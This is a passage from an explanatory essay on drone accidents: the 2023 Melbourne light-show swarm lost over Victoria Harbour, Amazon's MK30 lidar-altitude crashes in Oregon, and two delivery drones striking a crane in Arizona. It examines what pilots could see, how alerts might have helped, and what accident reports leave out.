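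Australia's regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), approves pilots by name to fly more than one drone at a time. It also requires companies to follow their own approved manuals. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025), a final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how these rules applied to a light show with 500 drones. The company's manual required two pilots, only one of whom needed CASA's approval, and one ground worker for every 100 drones.

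That comes to 250 drones for each pilot, 25 times as many as at Flytrex. This ratio is less alarming for display drones because they spend ten minutes following a fixed choreography in one place and never decide where to go next. A limit on drones per person that ignored what the drones do would be too strict for display companies or too lax for delivery companies.

Approving pilots by name also has a weakness. The light-show company tested its pilots when it bought a new type of aircraft, and otherwise every one or two years. When the manufacturer changed the control software, a pilot could fly with the new version for up to two years before anyone checked whether they understood it.

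### Melbourne: a wind reading in the corner of the screen

On the evening of 14 July 2023, a pilot launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne. The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 18 miles per hour. A recent software update had added the wind speed to the top right corner of the pilot's screen, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew it was there.

The times in this table come from the ATSB's account, and count from the moment the pilot gave the launch command.

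| Time | What happened | Wind speed on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 seconds | The wind reaches the drones' limit | 18 mph |
| About 20 seconds | 85 drones show errors | 22 mph |
| 56 seconds | The swarm starts moving from the launch site to the show area | 19 mph |
| 88 seconds | The pilot orders the swarm to hold position, but has not selected any drones | Rising |
| 93 seconds | The pilot repeats the order, and the connected drones receive it | Rising |
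| About 96 seconds | The wind passes twice the limit | 41 mph |
| 135 to 155 seconds | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones | Falling |

The harbour took 427 of the drones, and divers recovered 236.

The drones' data were correct, unlike the reading from Drone 7's broken gauge. Each drone had reported that it was out of position, and the software had correctly estimated the wind from the drones' tilt, motor speed and drift. But the software displayed the position reports and the wind estimate in different places and did not show that the wind had pushed the drones out of position.

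The error boxes made the problem look smaller than it was. When a drone was more than about two and a half feet from its target, the software showed a blue box with a "T", for "too far". Blue meant that the pilot only needed to monitor the drone. That is reasonable for one drone, but when 85 drift at once, the most likely cause is something that affects them all. The software could have combined the warnings into one message: "85 drones out of position because of wind. Wind 22 mph, limit 18 mph." HAExA's assistant agent merges messages in this way.

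Such a message would have left the pilot about 36 seconds to act before the swarm moved out over the water. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed the wind speed. This claim was made in hindsight, but it is believable because the pilot had called off most of a test the night before when the wind was too strong.

The ATSB was more cautious and did not count the missing alert as a cause of the accident, because it could not determine whether an alert would have made the pilot aware of both the readout and the breach of the limit. It still called the missing alert a safety issue and recommended that the manufacturer add an alert. An alert written as a full sentence seems more promising than a flashing number, because the pilot could have understood it without knowing about the readout. However, the pilot would still have had to notice it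 among dozens of error boxes.

It is harder to say how many drones the pilot could have saved. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, so ordering them all home would probably have caused collisions. Holding position did not work either. In the strongest wind, the motors ran at full power and still couldn't keep the drones up, so they sank towards the water while the screen still showed "L", for loiter. The letter correctly showed the drones' command, but not their actual movement. Drone 7's screen could mislead an operator in the same way if it displayed "returning to base" while a headwind pushed the drone backwards. Adding the distance to base, and whether it is shrinking, would reveal the problem.

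The best opportunity came before launch. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured a wind of 16 miles per hour at ground level, just under the limit, and the pilot pointed out that they had not measured the gusts at show height. One gust on the ground had already reached 33 miles per hour. The company's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone to measure the wind, but the checklists didn't mention this option and the pilot didn't know about it.

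The pilot also had little time to think. A boat's mast stood in the swarm's path, and moving the show to avoid it took 18 of the last 30 minutes, with telephone help from a colleague who knew the software. The copilot was out of practice and left some of a copilot's usual tasks to the pilot. The copilot, who outranked the pilot as the company's chief remote pilot, also thought conditions were good enough to launch. The port had allowed only 15 minutes for the show, the client was waiting for an answer, and two new executives had travelled to watch.

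An on-screen explanation would not have removed that pressure. The company has since changed its procedures so that every show has two CASA-approved pilots, a single drone tests the wind first, and the crew must decide at set points in the launch sequence whether to continue.

### Oregon: landing 200 feet up

In Melbourne, the pilot missed correct information that the drones had, but at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024, the drones' own information was wrong. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article, describes how an MK30 delivery drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet, it switched off all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet.

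Both drones measured their height with lidar, which times reflected pulses of laser light. The readings were wrong, and both drones registered that they were already on the ground. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) probable cause for one of the crashes: a recent software update led to an improper altitude indication, and the drone lost engine power in flight.

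An object dropped from 217 feet reaches the ground in about 3.7 seconds, ignoring air resistance, and from 183 feet in about 3.4. A pilot would barely have had time to read a message, let alone respond. A faithful explanation of the drone's decision, "motors off because the drone has landed", would also have been wrong, and pilots expect to see that message at the end of a delivery.

Only the drone itself could have detected this error in time, by checking one sensor against another. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches underneath that pressed in when it touched the ground, which the MK30 lacks. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. If the lidar had indicated ground while both switches indicated air, the motors would have kept running.

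Amazon calls Bloomberg's account misleading. Its spokesperson said that it was irresponsible to assume one system would have prevented an accident involving another, and that the company had found other ways to do what the switches did. Amazon has since changed the software to use several sensor inputs, so that a single bad lidar reading can't cause a crash. This change follows the same principle as the old switches, whether or not they would have prevented these two crashes.

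Sources agree that the lidar gave a false altitude but disagree about the cause. Bloomberg reported light rain that day and, according to NTSB documents it reviewed, an update had caused the error by making the sensors more sensitive to rain. DroneDJ (2025) gives the same explanation. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* points out that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area. The cause would matter for designing a warning, because a message such as "rain may affect altitude readings" would not have appeared on a dry day.

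The pilots had more time to act in the four minutes between the crashes than during either fall. Someone who knew why the first drone had fallen could have told the second to hold its position, but they would first have had to notice in the data that the first drone had recorded a landing at 217 feet. Holding might only have postponed the second crash, since that drone had the same software and would have had to land eventually, but the people in charge could at least have cleared the ground beneath it.

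Contingency plans can fail in tests too. In February 2025, also at Pendleton, Amazon tested how an MK30 would handle an emergency landing just after a delivery. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the testers put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30 while it hovered. The test ended in a collision that badly damaged the MK30. If Drone 7 had obstacles above and below it, a message that it was "making a contingency landing" would reassure its operator too much. The operator would also need to know whether the landing area was clear.

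### Arizona: a crane on the route

On 1 October 2025, ten months after the Oregon crashes, Amazon again lost two drones within minutes of each other, this time on commercial flights. Both hit the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona. The sequence below combines the factual narratives for the two drones from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records.

| Time | Event |
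|---|---|
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds nothing in the way |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers at a building site raise a mobile crane |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone climbs and leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:49:03 | The first drone's data stop about 150 feet from the crane |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone leaves on the same route |
| 9:58:04 | The second drone starts to drop from about 200 feet |
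| 9:58:08 | The second drone loses contact |

Nobody was hurt, though a battery caught fire. The sky was clear and the wind calm.

The drones were following their planned route at about 200 feet, and their flight plans showed no obstacles. AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon's review found no fault in the drones or the technology supporting them. The drones did what the company had designed them to do, but with out-of-date information about their surroundings. If that is right, the collision wasn't quite a malfunction, nor was it an expectation gap or a planned contingency. The pilot would have seen an ordinary flight, without an unexpected turn to ask about.

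Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane that went up just after the morning scan could stand for about five hours before anyone looked again. The screen could have displayed "route last checked at 6:58", which would have been useful to a pilot who knew about building work nearby. But showing people the age of information backfired in the transparency experiment that tried it, so the label might not have helped.

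The heights are also uncertain. The crane driver estimated that the crane reached about 197 feet and that the drones hit it between 150 and 165 feet. The first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and a pilot who saw an altitude of "200 feet" would not have known which. Even if the drone's figure was exact, the route would have cleared the top of the crane by only three feet.

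An explanation could have done little for the first drone, because it reached the crane only 99 seconds after leaving the delivery centre and no one at Amazon seems to have known that the crane was there.

The second drone was still at the delivery centre when the first drone's data stopped, and it stayed there for another seven minutes and 22 seconds. In that time, software could have reported, "Contact lost with Drone 6, cause unknown. Drone 7 is about to take the same route." This would have been almost as useful as reporting that the first drone had hit a crane, which no software could have done. Keeping the second drone on the ground would have delayed only one delivery.

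It is not clear whether anyone saw such a message. The narrative for the second drone in NTSB Reports covers its flight path and the damage in detail, but not what the pilots saw, whether they knew that the first drone was missing, or whether they tried to stop the second. The crane driver had felt the first impact, stopped work and was looking at the damage when the second drone arrived, but the narratives mention no contact between the building site and Amazon before then.

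Because of this gap, the accident doesn't show whether the pilots needed a better explanation or a better rule. A rule looks safer. If the software held every departure on a route where a drone had just disappeared until a person released it, safety would not depend on someone noticing a message while supervising several other drones. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, cited the two strikes in its response to Part 108 and argued that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. Amazon said it would change its procedures to look out for moving obstacles.

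### What accident reports leave out

In both of Amazon's double accidents, the first crash contained the warning that the second drone's supervisor needed. This pattern is useful to designers, but it comes from only two cases, and nobody knows how often a pilot has lost one drone and saved the next. If the pilot in Arizona had kept the second drone on the ground, the NTSB would have reported on one damaged drone and might have covered the pilot's good decision in a single sentence.

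Good supervision rarely appears in public records. Wischnewsky's decision to bring a drone back out of the wind is known only because he told a journalist. Suppose delivery drones send 1,000 false battery messages in a year and pilots catch 950 of them. Investigators might hear about a few of the other 50. Someone reading their files would think pilots always believe a faulty gauge, when in this example they catch 95% of the false messages.

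The number of flights makes the gap larger. In KIRO 7's article, Bobby Healy of Manna expects his company and its main competitors to make about 10 million deliveries in 2026. If pilots had to step in on one flight in 1,000, they would intervene 10,000 times that year. Companies publish hardly anything about these interventions, so it is impossible to calculate how often pilots step in, how often they are right to, or how often a message on the screen prompts them.

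Investigators don't look into every accident. The NTSB declined to investigate when an Amazon drone struck a cable in Waco, Texas. Several of the accidents it has investigated happened at Amazon's test range, where the company says it pushes drones to their limits, and where faults in new software are more likely than in daily service. The investigated accidents are therefore better evidence of how a drone can fail than of how often delivery drones fail.

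The Melbourne accident is the only one of the three with a record of what the person in charge could see, largely because the company's checklist required pilots to record the computer's screen before every show. The recording included the pilots' conversations, so investigators could establish that the wind speed was visible, when it passed the limit, and that neither pilot mentioned it. The Arizona narratives rely on flight data and statements from the people involved, which are enough to reconstruct the drones' paths but not the pilots' decisions.

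The ATSB's investigation into the loss of 89 display drones over Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026 may provide more evidence. For deliveries, the easiest improvement would be to copy the Melbourne checklist. A company could find out within months how many false messages its pilots catch if it recorded their screens and logged each intervention, along with the message that preceded it and what later turned out to be true.
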